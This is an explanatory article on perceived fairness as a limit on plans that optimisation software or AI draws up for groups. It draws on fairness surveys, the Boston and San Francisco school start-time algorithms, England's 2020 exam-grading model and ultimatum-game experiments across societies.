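# Perceived fairness as a limit on plans that AI designs for groups

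## What does it mean for perceived fairness to be a binding constraint?

Perceived fairness is how fair a plan or process seems to the people it affects. Economists have studied it since the 1980s as a limit on what firms, governments and other planners can do, because people sometimes stop a plan they think is unfair, even when it would raise the total benefit to the group. The idea now also applies to software that draws up plans for whole groups. Some of this software uses ordinary optimisation, which searches a huge number of possible arrangements for the one with the best score, and some uses AI that has learned from data what to propose.

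Such software produces a collective solution, meaning one plan, rule or division that applies to every member of a group. Examples include a school district's timetable, such as the one an algorithm produced for Boston's public schools in 2017, a redistribution rule that sets how much tax people on each income pay and who receives the money, and a chatbot's division of chores among four flatmates. Nobody can opt for a private version, so a family still has to follow a new school timetable that ruins its mornings.

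### Efficiency and fairness

A plan is efficient when it produces the largest total benefit by the designer's measure, such as money saved on buses, hours of sleep or national income. A plan that is efficient by one measure can do badly by another. Economists also use a stricter standard, the Pareto improvement, which leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A plan is Pareto-efficient when nobody can gain without someone else losing. The plan with the largest total may not be a Pareto improvement on what people have now. For example, starting some schools at 7.15 might save a district millions on buses and raise the total a great deal, while the children at those schools lose an hour's sleep.

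Outcome fairness, often called distributive fairness, concerns who gets what. Procedural fairness concerns how somebody reaches the decision, including who has a say in it. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) describes what people look for in each. People judge outcomes by whether the shares follow a norm such as equity, equality or need, and procedures by whether they are transparent, consistent and impartial. The explanations and respect they get from whoever decides also matter. The flatmates can find the hours on their rota fair and still object that one of them wrote the prompt alone.

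A plan can be fair by some standard even if people don't think it is fair. A formal standard is a test that a computer can run. For example, a program can check from everyone's stated preferences whether a division is envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. A moral standard is a claim about what people owe one another, and it could be correct even if nobody in the group believed it. Perceived fairness is whether the group's members think the plan is fair, which a survey can measure.

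Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a system can pass a formal test of fairness and still seem unjust to the people subject to it, partly because they judge it by their own, often incomplete, understanding of how it works. Their paper is conceptual and at an early stage, with no data of its own. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports data in which formal and perceived fairness are related, with people calling envy-free divisions fair more often than divisions that met only weaker formal tests.

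### The constraint as an optimisation problem

A designer who ignores acceptance picks the plan *x* with the largest total benefit, *B*(*x*). A designer who has to get the plan past the people affected solves a different problem:

maximise *B*(*x*) subject to *a*(*x*) ≥ *t*

Here *a*(*x*) is the share of the group that will accept plan *x*, and *t* is the share the plan needs to go ahead. The constraint binds if dropping it would allow a plan with a larger total; otherwise the designer can ignore it.

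Suppose that 100 households have three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Total benefit | Households that accept |
|--|--|--|
| A | 300 | 40% |
| B | 260 | 55% |
| C | 200 | 80% |

If 40% is enough, all three plans pass, so the households get plan A and the constraint does not bind. With a threshold of 50%, A fails and B is the best plan left, so the constraint reduces the benefit by 300 − 260 = 40. With a threshold of 60%, only C passes and the reduction is 100, a third of the benefit on offer. The reduction grows in jumps, because every threshold above 55% and up to 80% gives C. Above 80%, no plan passes, and the households keep what they have and forgo the full 300.

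The law seldom sets the threshold, which varies by group. A referendum needs about half the voters, but four flatmates probably all need to agree. A school board may give way to a few hundred angry parents, so its threshold is in effect far above a majority. Acceptance figures can also change. If a better explanation raised acceptance of plan A from 40% to 50%, households with a 50% threshold would gain 40 without any change to the plan.

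The 60 households that turn down plan A may do so because they would lose money by it, in which case self-interest stops the plan. Fairness is the binding constraint only if the same households, with the same gains and losses, would have accepted the plan had they thought it fair. Experimenters can separate the two motives by offering people a deal that benefits them and seeing whether they refuse it, as in the ultimatum game, where a responder can turn down a share of some money and leave both sides with nothing. They can also ask people who have no stake. Outside the laboratory, the motives are much harder to separate because people's views lean towards their interests. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence consistent with a self-serving bias in what people believe about the sources of inequality.

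### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "fairness as a constraint" goes back to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986). They wanted to explain why popular events sell out at standard prices and why many employers do not cut wages when unemployment is high, even though textbook theory predicts that firms raise prices whenever demand exceeds supply. They proposed that firms seek profit within limits set by the law, their budgets and the public's idea of fair dealing. To learn what the public considered fair, they telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 and read them short scenarios.

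In one scenario, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% called this unfair. In another, a photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour. After a nearby factory closes and other shops start hiring at $7, the owner cuts the employee's wage to match, which 83% called unfair. But when the employee left and the owner hired a replacement at $7, only 27% objected, although the shop's wage bill is the same either way. Kahneman and colleagues explain the gap with the idea of a reference transaction, the terms that people have come to regard as normal and that a current employee, unlike a new one, has a claim to.

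In this scheme, firms are also entitled to their usual profit. When a shortage raised the wholesale price of lettuce by 30 cents, 79% of respondents found it acceptable for the grocer to pass the whole increase on to customers. Respondents objected when a firm gained at its customers' expense. For example, 74% thought it unfair for a store to auction its last Cabbage Patch doll, a sought-after toy, in the week before Christmas, but only 21% did when the proceeds went to UNICEF. Both auctions give the doll to whoever will pay most for it, which is the efficient result by economists' usual measure, and the winning bidder pays the same amount in each.

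Kahneman and colleagues describe opinion and claim no moral authority for it. In their paper, "fair" is shorthand for what a substantial majority thinks is fair. They point out that people judge fairness against the usual terms because those terms are normal, whether or not they are just, and that people may come to accept terms they first resented. The paper has far more evidence on opinions than on firms giving up profit, but it includes one good case from the historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode. During a gasoline shortage on the American West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California held its prices and rationed its customers, though no government had imposed price controls or threatened to. The company's confidential documents show that its officers were concerned with appearing fair.

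Two decades later, Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, applied the idea to the design of allocation systems, which is closer to what planning software does now. Roth, an economist, had helped to build procedures that match children to schools and new doctors to jobs, and had found that distaste for certain transactions limits a design, "every bit as real as the constraints imposed by technology". In Boston, for example, a child has priority at a school that an older sibling already attends. Roth's team offered the city two procedures for assigning places. One would have let two children "trade" sibling priorities, to the benefit of both, when each preferred the school where the other had priority. Boston chose the other procedure because such trades seemed inappropriate.

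Repugnance is broader than perceived unfairness. It includes objections from people whom a transaction does not affect, and "unfair" is only one of the milder words that Roth offers for it. Roth's history shows that the constraint can loosen or tighten over time. Lending at interest was once widely repugnant, and slave markets once operated openly in the United States, so a lack of resistance to a practice is no evidence that it is just. Repugnance is also difficult to predict. A 1990 American law that let firms trade rights to pollute passed with little controversy, but a year later a World Bank memo about the efficiency of moving polluting industries to poor countries caused a furore.

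A designer can sometimes work around the obstacle by looking for a better version of plan B. Most countries forbid the sale of kidneys, but doctors and patients accept an exchange in which two patients, each with a willing but incompatible donor, swap donors. Roth and colleagues helped organise such exchanges in New England. These exchanges capture some of the gains a market would bring.

### People hold different ideals of fairness

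Large majorities in Toronto and Vancouver agreed about snow shovels, but people agree less readily on how to divide something they have produced together. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school (*The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, 2007). Each student chose how much money to invest, and chance decided whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. The experimenters then paired the students, told them what each had invested and earned, and asked each to propose a split of the joint income.

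If one student in a pair invests 100 kroner at the low rate and produces 200, while the other invests 200 at the high rate and produces 800, three ideals of fairness give three different divisions of the 1,000.

| Ideal | Rule | Fair split | Estimated share of students |
|--|--|--|--|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 500 / 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Shares in proportion to what each invested | 333 / 667 | 38.1% |
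| Libertarian | Each keeps what he or she produced | 200 / 800 | 18.4% |

The percentages are estimates because the students also liked money. On average they offered the other person 27% of the pot, which is less than any of the ideals would recommend on average. Cappelen and colleagues therefore modelled each student as maximising

*V* = *γy* − *β*(*y* − *m*)² / 2*X*

where *X* is the joint income, *y* the amount the student takes, *m* the amount the student thinks fair, and *γ* and *β* the weights on money and on fairness. The best choice is *y* = *m* + *γX*/*β*: the fair share plus a helping of self-interest, which shrinks as the student cares more about fairness. By watching the same student in different situations, the researchers could estimate how common each ideal was, apart from how strongly people held it.

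No single ideal is held by half the participants, so in a group like this one, a plan that follows one ideal exactly would start with only minority support. A compromise might do better, since the squared term makes large departures from *m* disproportionately worse than small ones, though the experiment did not test this assumption of the model.

Later studies went beyond students and asked people to divide money in which they had no stake. Almås and colleagues describe an experiment in which spectators from the general public in the United States and Norway decided the pay of two strangers who had done the same online job. One worker had $6 and the other nothing, either because of a lottery or because the first had performed better. A third version also used a lottery, but redistribution destroyed half of whatever a spectator took from the winner. Spectators in both countries accepted much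 more inequality when it came from performance than from luck. The loss had no significant effect on how much inequality Americans accepted and only a weakly significant effect for Norwegians. This should worry a designer who hopes to win people over by showing that a plan produces a larger total.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The source of an inequality mattered substantially more to participants than the cost of removing it, and views differed between countries mainly on whether inequality due to luck is fair. The view that performance justifies inequality and luck does not is most common in the West. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press summary of the study, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing what people had gained by chance. In a related experiment,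 described in NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*, adults decided whether to even out the pay of two children who had done the same task. In Norway 62% equalised it fully, compared with 19% in Shanghai. A plan that compensates people for bad luck would presumably meet its threshold more easily in Oslo than in Shanghai, even if its total benefit were the same in both.

### How people stop a plan, and when they cannot

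People's opinions constrain a plan only if they can act on them. They can vote. In one of Roth's examples, Californians voted 60% to 40% in 1998 to ban the sale of horsemeat for human consumption. They can also protest, as politicians did in 2003 against a government-funded market for bets on terrorism-related events, which its backers scrapped amid the publicity. Or they can go to court, where judges may side with public feeling even against the people who want the transaction. In 1995 France's Council of State upheld local bans on dwarf tossing because it considered the practice an affront to human dignity, although the man who had sued to overturn the bans earned his living from it.

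People can also leave when they think they are being treated unfairly. In the survey by Kahneman and colleagues, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Others may stay but not comply, as when housemates ignore a chore rota.

Where people have none of these means, a thoroughly unpopular plan can still go ahead. People's power to refuse a plan need not match their anger at it. In the survey results described by Kahneman and colleagues, the strongest reaction was to a landlord who learns that a tenant has taken a job very close to the house and is unlikely to move, and so raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Some 91% called this unfair, but the landlord can do it precisely because the tenant is stuck.

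Something similar may apply to national policy. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that a policy's chance of adoption in the United States rises with support among business groups and the richest tenth and is uncorrelated with the preferences of the average American. Evidence from other countries is mixed. If Gilens and Page are right, adoption depends on acceptance by a small group, whose members may judge fairness differently from most people.

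Preuss and colleagues ran the two-worker experiment with 271 Cornell MBA students, as stand-ins for a future elite. They measured inequality by the Gini index, which is 0 when pay is equal and 1 when one worker gets everything. After a lottery, the students left an average Gini of 0.43, against about 0.36 in a representative American sample. When redistribution wasted half the money, the students' average rose by 0.20, whereas ordinary Americans had barely reacted. The students were dividing six dollars between strangers, so the results are weak evidence about legislators. But these students would accept a plan that trades equality for a larger total more readily than the public would.

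## What happened when optimised plans met the public?

In December 2017, Boston's school board approved a reform of the city's school hours. About two weeks later, the district dropped the new timetable, which an algorithm had produced, because of protests. By the district's measures, this timetable was cheaper than the old one, better for teenagers' sleep and more equal between racial groups. Two of the algorithm's three designers later helped San Francisco change its school hours, and the new times took effect there.

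### How the algorithm chose Boston's school hours

Transport took up more than a tenth of Boston's $1 billion schools budget. A bus can serve several schools each morning if they start at different times, so start times affect how many buses a district needs. Most of Boston's times dated from 1990, when the district sorted its schools into three tiers starting at 7.30, 8.30 and 9.30. Schools were supposed to rotate through the tiers every five years, but nobody enforced the rule.

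By 2017 the old school start times favoured better-off families. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) found that elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. It also found that 74% of high school students started before 8.00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8.30 or later for teenagers.

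The three researchers, then at MIT, had won the district's competition to improve its bus routes. Their routing method first assigns each student to a stop within walking distance and joins the stops into trips. It does this in several ways for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. Then it picks one version per school so that the district can reuse as many buses as possible, which may not be the version that would suit that school best on its own. Finally, it writes an itinerary for each bus.

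Choosing start times is a harder problem, because it means searching over timetables as well as routes. The method gives every timetable a cost and looks for the lowest:

minimise Σ *c*(*S*, *t*) + Σ *c*(*S*, *t*, *S′*, *t′*)

The first sum adds up how bad each school's start time *t* is by the district's standards, for instance because many teenagers would start before 8.00. The second sum measures how well the start times of each pair of schools fit together. If one school starts at 7.30 and its neighbour at 8.30, one bus can serve both, so the pair adds little to the sum. If both start at 7.30, the district needs another bus.

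Because of these pairs, the best time for one school depends on the times of many others. The algorithm picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the rest fixed, and repeats this with other schools until the total stops improving.

The district decided what counted as a cost and how much weight each cost carried. After a consultation that began in 2016, it settled on four aims, which it wanted to achieve equitably: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary pupils leaving after 4.00 p.m., priority for schools with many special-education students, and savings to spend in classrooms. None of these aims concerned how much a school's hours would change, although a penalty for large changes would have fitted easily into the first sum.

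The timetable the district chose would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8.00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4.00 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Estimates of the saving range from $12 million a year (*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*) to as much as $18 million (Bertsimas and colleagues). Parents most wanted a start between 8.00 and 9.00. According to the district's racial analysis, which the law professor Ellen Goodman describes in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), 39% of white students started in that window under the old timetable, a larger share than in any other group. Under the new timetable, about 54% of students in each major racial group would have done so.

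Achieving these gains would have meant new hours for about 85% of the city's 125 schools (Goodman gives 84%), with a median change of one hour.

### From approval to withdrawal

The School Committee, Boston's school board, voted unanimously for the reform in early December. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, it approved a policy that all future timetables should optimise the district's stated aims. Families then learned their own schools' new start times. The Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* reported that seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier. Five would open at least two hours later. Some elementary schools would move from 9.30 to 7.15.

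A petition collected more than 4,500 signatures within three days and eventually passed 8,000. Dozens of parents protested at the mayor's Christmas tree lighting, according to CBS News' *Boston Parents Voice Opposition To Plan For Earlier School Start Time*. WGBH (2017) reported that more than 80 parents, students and officials signed up to complain at a School Committee meeting on 13 December. Some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Five city councillors asked the committee to delay the changes.

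On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, announced that the district would not use the new times in the coming school year. In his statement, which WHDH published in full, Chang still defended the plan's aims and described inequities in the existing hours. He said the district was withdrawing the plan because the changes disrupted family schedules more than it had intended.

Academic papers report this ending differently. In a manuscript from January 2019, Bertsimas and colleagues report the unanimous vote and then the protests, but they describe the result as a delay to adjust the objectives. The abstract of the published version, *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes* (2019), ends with the vote and omits the withdrawal, so anyone who read only the abstract would think the plan had succeeded. *Bus Routing Optimization* states that the district did not implement the plan because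 of vocal opposition.

### What Boston's families objected to

Many of them stood to lose something substantial. One father told WHDH that a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. Parents interviewed by Metro expected to pay far more for childcare after a 1.55 dismissal. Others worried about children's sleep, or had children at several schools and would have to manage several bus schedules. The district offered these families nothing in return and planned to spend its savings on classrooms across the city. These losses are enough to explain the families' refusal without a theory of fairness, especially as people tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

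But some of the complaints were about fairness. The Dorchester Reporter found many parents who supported later starts for high schools but did not see why their own schools had to change so much. These parents objected to how the plan distributed its burdens, though they had a personal stake because they would bear them. Two civil-rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust. Their objection is better evidence of a judgement about fairness, since the organisations themselves would not have to cope with new school hours such as a 1.55 finish.

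The district also measured equity differently from the civil-rights groups. It counted how many students in each racial group would get a popular start time, while the civil-rights groups considered how a change of hours would burden a family with little money and a fixed shift at work. A timetable that does well on the district's measure can still be hard on these families.

The objectors did not represent the whole city. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, signed a newspaper article against the district's handling of the plan but had second thoughts after meeting the plan's designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families are white. Ito suspects that families who gained from the plan paid less attention to it. If so, the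 protest showed how angry the families who lost out were, but little about what share of all families would have accepted the new hours.

The district had consulted widely, so a lack of voice (the chance to state a view before a decision) is not an obvious explanation. Its survey covered the parents of about 7,500 students and some 2,100 staff, according to slides from Boston Public Schools, and it held 17 community meetings. But Goodman argues that the consultation never conveyed how the new hours would change students' days, and that families had no chance to try out the model. People could comment on the aims, but they saw the timetable only when it was nearly final.

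The survey's question about start times was also bound to mislead, because it asked which times parents preferred and so could not show how many would accept a change. Most preferred a time between 8.00 and 8.30. At one school that started at 7.30, only 17% of parents chose that time as their favourite. Yet families had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing hours, even when they would never have chosen them.

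Even those preferences were expensive to satisfy. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that each extra point on the district's satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. They concluded that no timetable could please most people, and that the district should optimise for broad aims that people shared. The protests showed the weakness in that reasoning, because a parent can agree that teenagers should sleep longer and still object to a 7.15 start for a six-year-old.

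The new hours were due to start nine months after the announcement, and the parent who started the petition told Metro that this was not enough time for families to reschedule their lives.

Ito believes that people also disliked having an algorithm decide, and the protest signs support that. But the same district adopted bus routes from the same researchers. Their 2017 routing plan could serve every school with 530 buses, down from the 650 used by planners working by hand. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to keep the transition smooth, and still saved almost $5 million. Average ride times stayed at about 23 minutes. Route Fifty (2019) reported that the district was using the algorithm for a third year, with staff adjusting its routes by hand during the year.

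Boston's families rejected the new timetable but not the new bus routes, although algorithms produced both. The timetable meant much more change to their mornings than the routes did. The district had also given up more than half of the possible reduction in buses to make the routes easier to introduce, but it tried to introduce nearly all of the timetable reform at once.

Ito thinks that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole, though he doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. Goodman thinks it possible that the change was unacceptable to too many families, however the district explained it. She suggests that rerunning the algorithm with more weight on stability might have won more support, though the timetable would have been somewhat less equitable. Ito reports that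 the designers could also have ruled out extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1.30. Nobody tried either remedy, so it is unknown how much, if anything, was lost because of perceived unfairness.

### San Francisco's timetable

San Francisco's school district approached Delarue in December 2020. A new California law required middle and high schools to start later by July 2022, and the district's schools had 18 or 19 different start times. Delarue worked with Martin and a third researcher, Zhen Lian, to change the method in light of what had happened in Boston.

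The researchers first replaced the detailed bus model with a rough approximation, which cut the time to produce a timetable from about 30 minutes to tens of seconds, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works. They then narrowed the possible timetables to a few thousand within the bus budget, and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet. Officials could tick a constraint, such as a latest finishing time, and see the best timetables that met it. If they disliked the result, they could change the constraints without waiting for the researchers. Delarue has described the aim as finding "good enough" solutions and leaving the choice among them to people who knew the schools.

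By April 2021 the district had its timetable, in which every school started at 7.50, 8.40 or 9.30. It announced the new hours on 25 May, and they took effect on 16 August. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2025) reports savings of more than $5 million a year and calls this the first optimisation-driven change of school start times in the United States.

They describe it as an update for all 133 schools, but the district's own announcement says that 48 schools kept their hours and only 15 moved by an hour or more (SFUSD, 2021). The table compares the two cities, with San Francisco's percentages based on the 127 schools in that announcement.

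| | Boston | San Francisco |
|--|--|--|
| Schools with new hours | 84–85% | 62% |
| Schools moving by an hour or more | At least four in ten | 12% |
| Notice | About nine months | Under 12 weeks |
| Outside pressure to change | None from state law | State law for middle and high schools |
| Hours in use just before | Mostly unchanged since 1990 | Temporary pandemic schedules |
| Work with the public or officials beforehand | Survey and 17 public meetings | Officials explored thousands of timetables |
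| Yearly saving | $12 million or more, forecast | Above $5 million, reported |
| Result | Withdrawn | In effect from August 2021 |

The best evidence of what San Francisco's families thought is a survey from spring 2022, several months after the change. It went to families and staff of elementary and K–8 schools, which take children up to about 14, and SFUSD (2022) said it was meant to show how the hours were working. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release about the study, describes a survey of nearly 28,000 people in which a majority approved of the changes.

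*Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student poster based on the same data, reports 6,304 responses, so the larger figure may be the number of people the district invited. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above neutral. Parents whose school got their first choice of the three start times averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for those who got their second choice and 1.84 for those who got their third.

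These parents had all gone through the same process, with the same notice and under the same law, but their answers ranged from fairly satisfied to very unsatisfied depending on the start time they received. This suggests that the process did little to console parents who got times they disliked. However, the survey asked about satisfaction, and someone can dislike a start time while thinking that the district chose it fairly. The survey also left out high schools. Patel found slightly lower satisfaction at schools where more people responded, so the average among all families could be lower than 3.26.

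### England's exam grades

England's best-known case is the statistical model that Ofqual, the exams regulator, used to award A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams. Most English universities base their offers on A-levels. Teachers submitted the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. The model predicted how many of each grade a school would have earned, mainly from its results in the previous three years and its current students' earlier exam scores, then assigned those grades in rank order. If it predicted two As for a class of 20, the two top-ranked students got them, however many As the teacher had expected.

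Ofqual wanted grades to mean the same as in other years, and by that measure the model did well. It gave about 28% of entries an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. Teachers' predictions were generous and would have given 38% of entries those grades. Ofqual also checked for bias and found gaps between social groups much like those of earlier years.

Students received their results on 13 August and learned that the model had lowered about 39% of their teachers' grades. They protested outside the Department for Education, chanting against the algorithm. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and awarded each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

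Much of the anger came from real losses, since a student given a lower grade could lose a university place. But students also had a complaint about the procedure that did not depend on how much they had lost. The model graded them partly on what other people at their school had achieved, so a brilliant student could be denied a top grade because nobody at the school had recently earned one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they have more such classes. Students also had little opportunity to challenge their individual results.

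The reversal was easier than Boston's because no student's grade fell and the burden went to universities with too many students to admit and to later applicants competing for the remaining places. The government faced angry families and had little immediate reason to resist, so the speed of the reversal is a poor measure of how unfair people thought the model was.

### Plans from 2025 and 2026

Newer projects try to involve the public earlier. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes work in Winston-Salem/Forsyth County, a North Carolina district with more than 50,000 students, where an optimiser proposed which neighbourhoods should go to which schools. The researchers used input from residents and policymakers to design the model and checked that its proposals did not put an undue burden on any demographic group. They acknowledge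 that they tested the effect of weights taken from the community survey only to a limited extent. This is an important weakness because the weights translate residents' opinions into a map. The study is about how to draw up such a plan, and Boston found that a well-designed consultation does not guarantee that families will accept the result.

Language models may replace the spreadsheets that San Francisco used. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, built AI agents that discuss a timetable with a user, turn vague wishes into constraints, and run an optimiser. They tested the agents on a small version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools and three start times, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 timetables. Other language models played the users, who were principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden rule for scoring timetables. Over nearly 3,500 conversations,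 the agents found the user's highest-scoring timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% when they were limited to one exchange.

This is good evidence that conversation helps software find out what one person wants, but no real family had to accept any of these timetables. A school timetable has to work for thousands of people who want different things, so a parent may be pleased with the conversation and still oppose the timetable that everyone gets.

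### What the cases can show about cause

Drossman and colleagues write that Boston's plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded, and that San Francisco shows the value of giving the tools to the people affected. Martin helped design both plans, so he knows them well but also has a stake in this account. The published descriptions of San Francisco do not fully support the account. UVA Darden and INFORMS describe officials and district leaders using the tool, and the large survey of families came after the new hours had begun. Boston's consultation with ordinary parents before its plan is better documented than San Francisco's.

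The cities also differed in too many other ways to single out one cause. San Francisco moved far fewer schools by an hour or more, it had a state law to comply with, and its families were returning after more than a year of disrupted schooling, a moment Delarue has called a chance to start with a clean slate. Any of these differences might have prevented a revolt even if the researchers had used Boston's method unchanged. But San Francisco might also have revolted if its officials had been given only one timetable.

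The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple explanations. Short notice is not enough to make a plan fail, because San Francisco's plan went ahead with much less notice than Boston gave. Using an optimiser is not enough either, because Boston's optimised bus routes went ahead. Consultation does not guarantee success, since Boston consulted thousands of people and still had a plan fail.

In 2021 Philadelphia's school district announced three standard start times for the following September, with many high schools starting earlier, against doctors' advice. A parent and disability advocate told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that the changes could be devastating and that families had had no say in them. WHYY's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule running counter to doctors* reported that principals felt blindsided too, but that the schedule was final. Resentment at the process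 did not stop the district from settling on a plan, whatever software it used. Boston's parents may have succeeded because they were better organised or had a more responsive mayor, neither of which has much to do with how unfair the plan seemed.

A district could test whether fairness matters apart from self-interest by letting a random half of its schools explore the timetables before the decision. It could then ask families in both halves whether they accepted the result, and compare schools with similar changes. Boston and San Francisco each used a single process for the whole district, so neither city offers this comparison.

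## Why do people refuse a deal that would leave them better off?

The protesters in Boston had real losses as well as complaints about fairness, so their protests cannot show whether people would turn down a plan that benefits them. Economists study that question with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The players are usually anonymous and play only once, so a responder cannot expect to get a better offer later by rejecting a low one.

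Suppose the sum is $10 and both players care only about their own money. A responder offered $1 accepts it because the alternative is nothing, and would accept one cent for the same reason. A proposer who foresees this offers one cent and keeps $9.99. The responder accepts, so no money is lost.

### What people do

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, with 21 pairs of players and sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Responders refused very few offers at first. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) mentions one refusal, of 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders refused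 five of the 21 offers.

Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. The refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state the lowest offer they would accept before seeing the real one, so the rate depends partly on how experimenters ask.

A refusal rate of 16% understates how much responders limit proposers, because most proposers avoid offers that people would refuse. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that responders almost always accept offers of 40–50% of the sum, and that acceptance drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. Other researchers estimate that responders refuse 40–60% of such low offers. A proposer therefore earns most by offering 40% or half. The risk of refusal limits proposers even when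 nobody refuses, since a proposer who could ignore it would keep nearly the whole sum.

Some of the generosity is voluntary. In the dictator game, the other person cannot refuse the offer, and many people still give something. But they typically give less than proposers offer in the ultimatum game, as Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*.

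What counts as a fair split also depends on the circumstances. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles of proposer and responder, proposers paid about twice as much as responders and offered them close to a third of the money. Equal splits are common in the standard game partly because neither player has earned the money.

### Differences between societies

Most of these players were students. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues had field researchers run the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with sums worth a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, compared with about 44% in industrial societies, and refusal rates varied even more.

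| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|--|--|--|--|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 8 |

The Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused offers above half about as often as low ones. In these societies, accepting a large gift makes the recipient subordinate and creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time. Henrich and colleagues think that players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled and acted accordingly. Differences in how much societies relied on markets and how much their members gained by working together explained 68% of the variation in average offers. Players' sex, age and relative wealth had no significant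 relation to their offers.

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports a second round of fieldwork, focused on refusals, with 1,762 adults in 15 populations. The sum to be divided was a day's local wage, and responders said in advance which offers they would accept, in steps of 10%. Overall, 56.5% refused an offer of 10%, but the share was below 15% in five societies and above 60% in four. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* points out that among Kenyan farmers, almost half refused even 30%.

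The researchers used these refusals to work out which offer would have earned a proposer the most in each population. It was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two, so in about half of the populations a proposer could have kept 90% of the money at little risk. A designer also could not easily have predicted who would refuse. Differences between populations accounted for about a third of the variation in the lowest offer people would take, and adding age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth explained only about 7% more.

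### Does refusal survive when the sums are large?

Turning down a dollar or two to make a point costs little, so people might behave differently when refusing costs more. In the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, larger sums reduced refusals, but only slightly. Raising the average sum by about half had the same effect as raising the responder's share by one percentage point.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested much larger sums in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*. They recruited 916 people from villages in north-east India, where low wages made very high stakes affordable. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours' pay. The instructions nudged proposers towards low offers, because the experiment would reveal little about refusals if everyone offered half. At the highest stake, responders refused one offer in 24. At the next-highest stake, about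 a month's income, they refused more than a quarter of offers, according to a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015).

The result at the highest stakes comes from only 24 people. If villagers in general refused 15% of such offers, a group that size would still produce one refusal or none about a tenth of the time. Polachek and colleagues also mention a call for larger samples. But the overall pattern agrees with the pooled results, and it is plausible that few people would give up a year's income to punish a stranger. Plans for a school or a shared flat seldom involve that much money, so the refusals at a month's income are more relevant to them.

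### Inequity aversion

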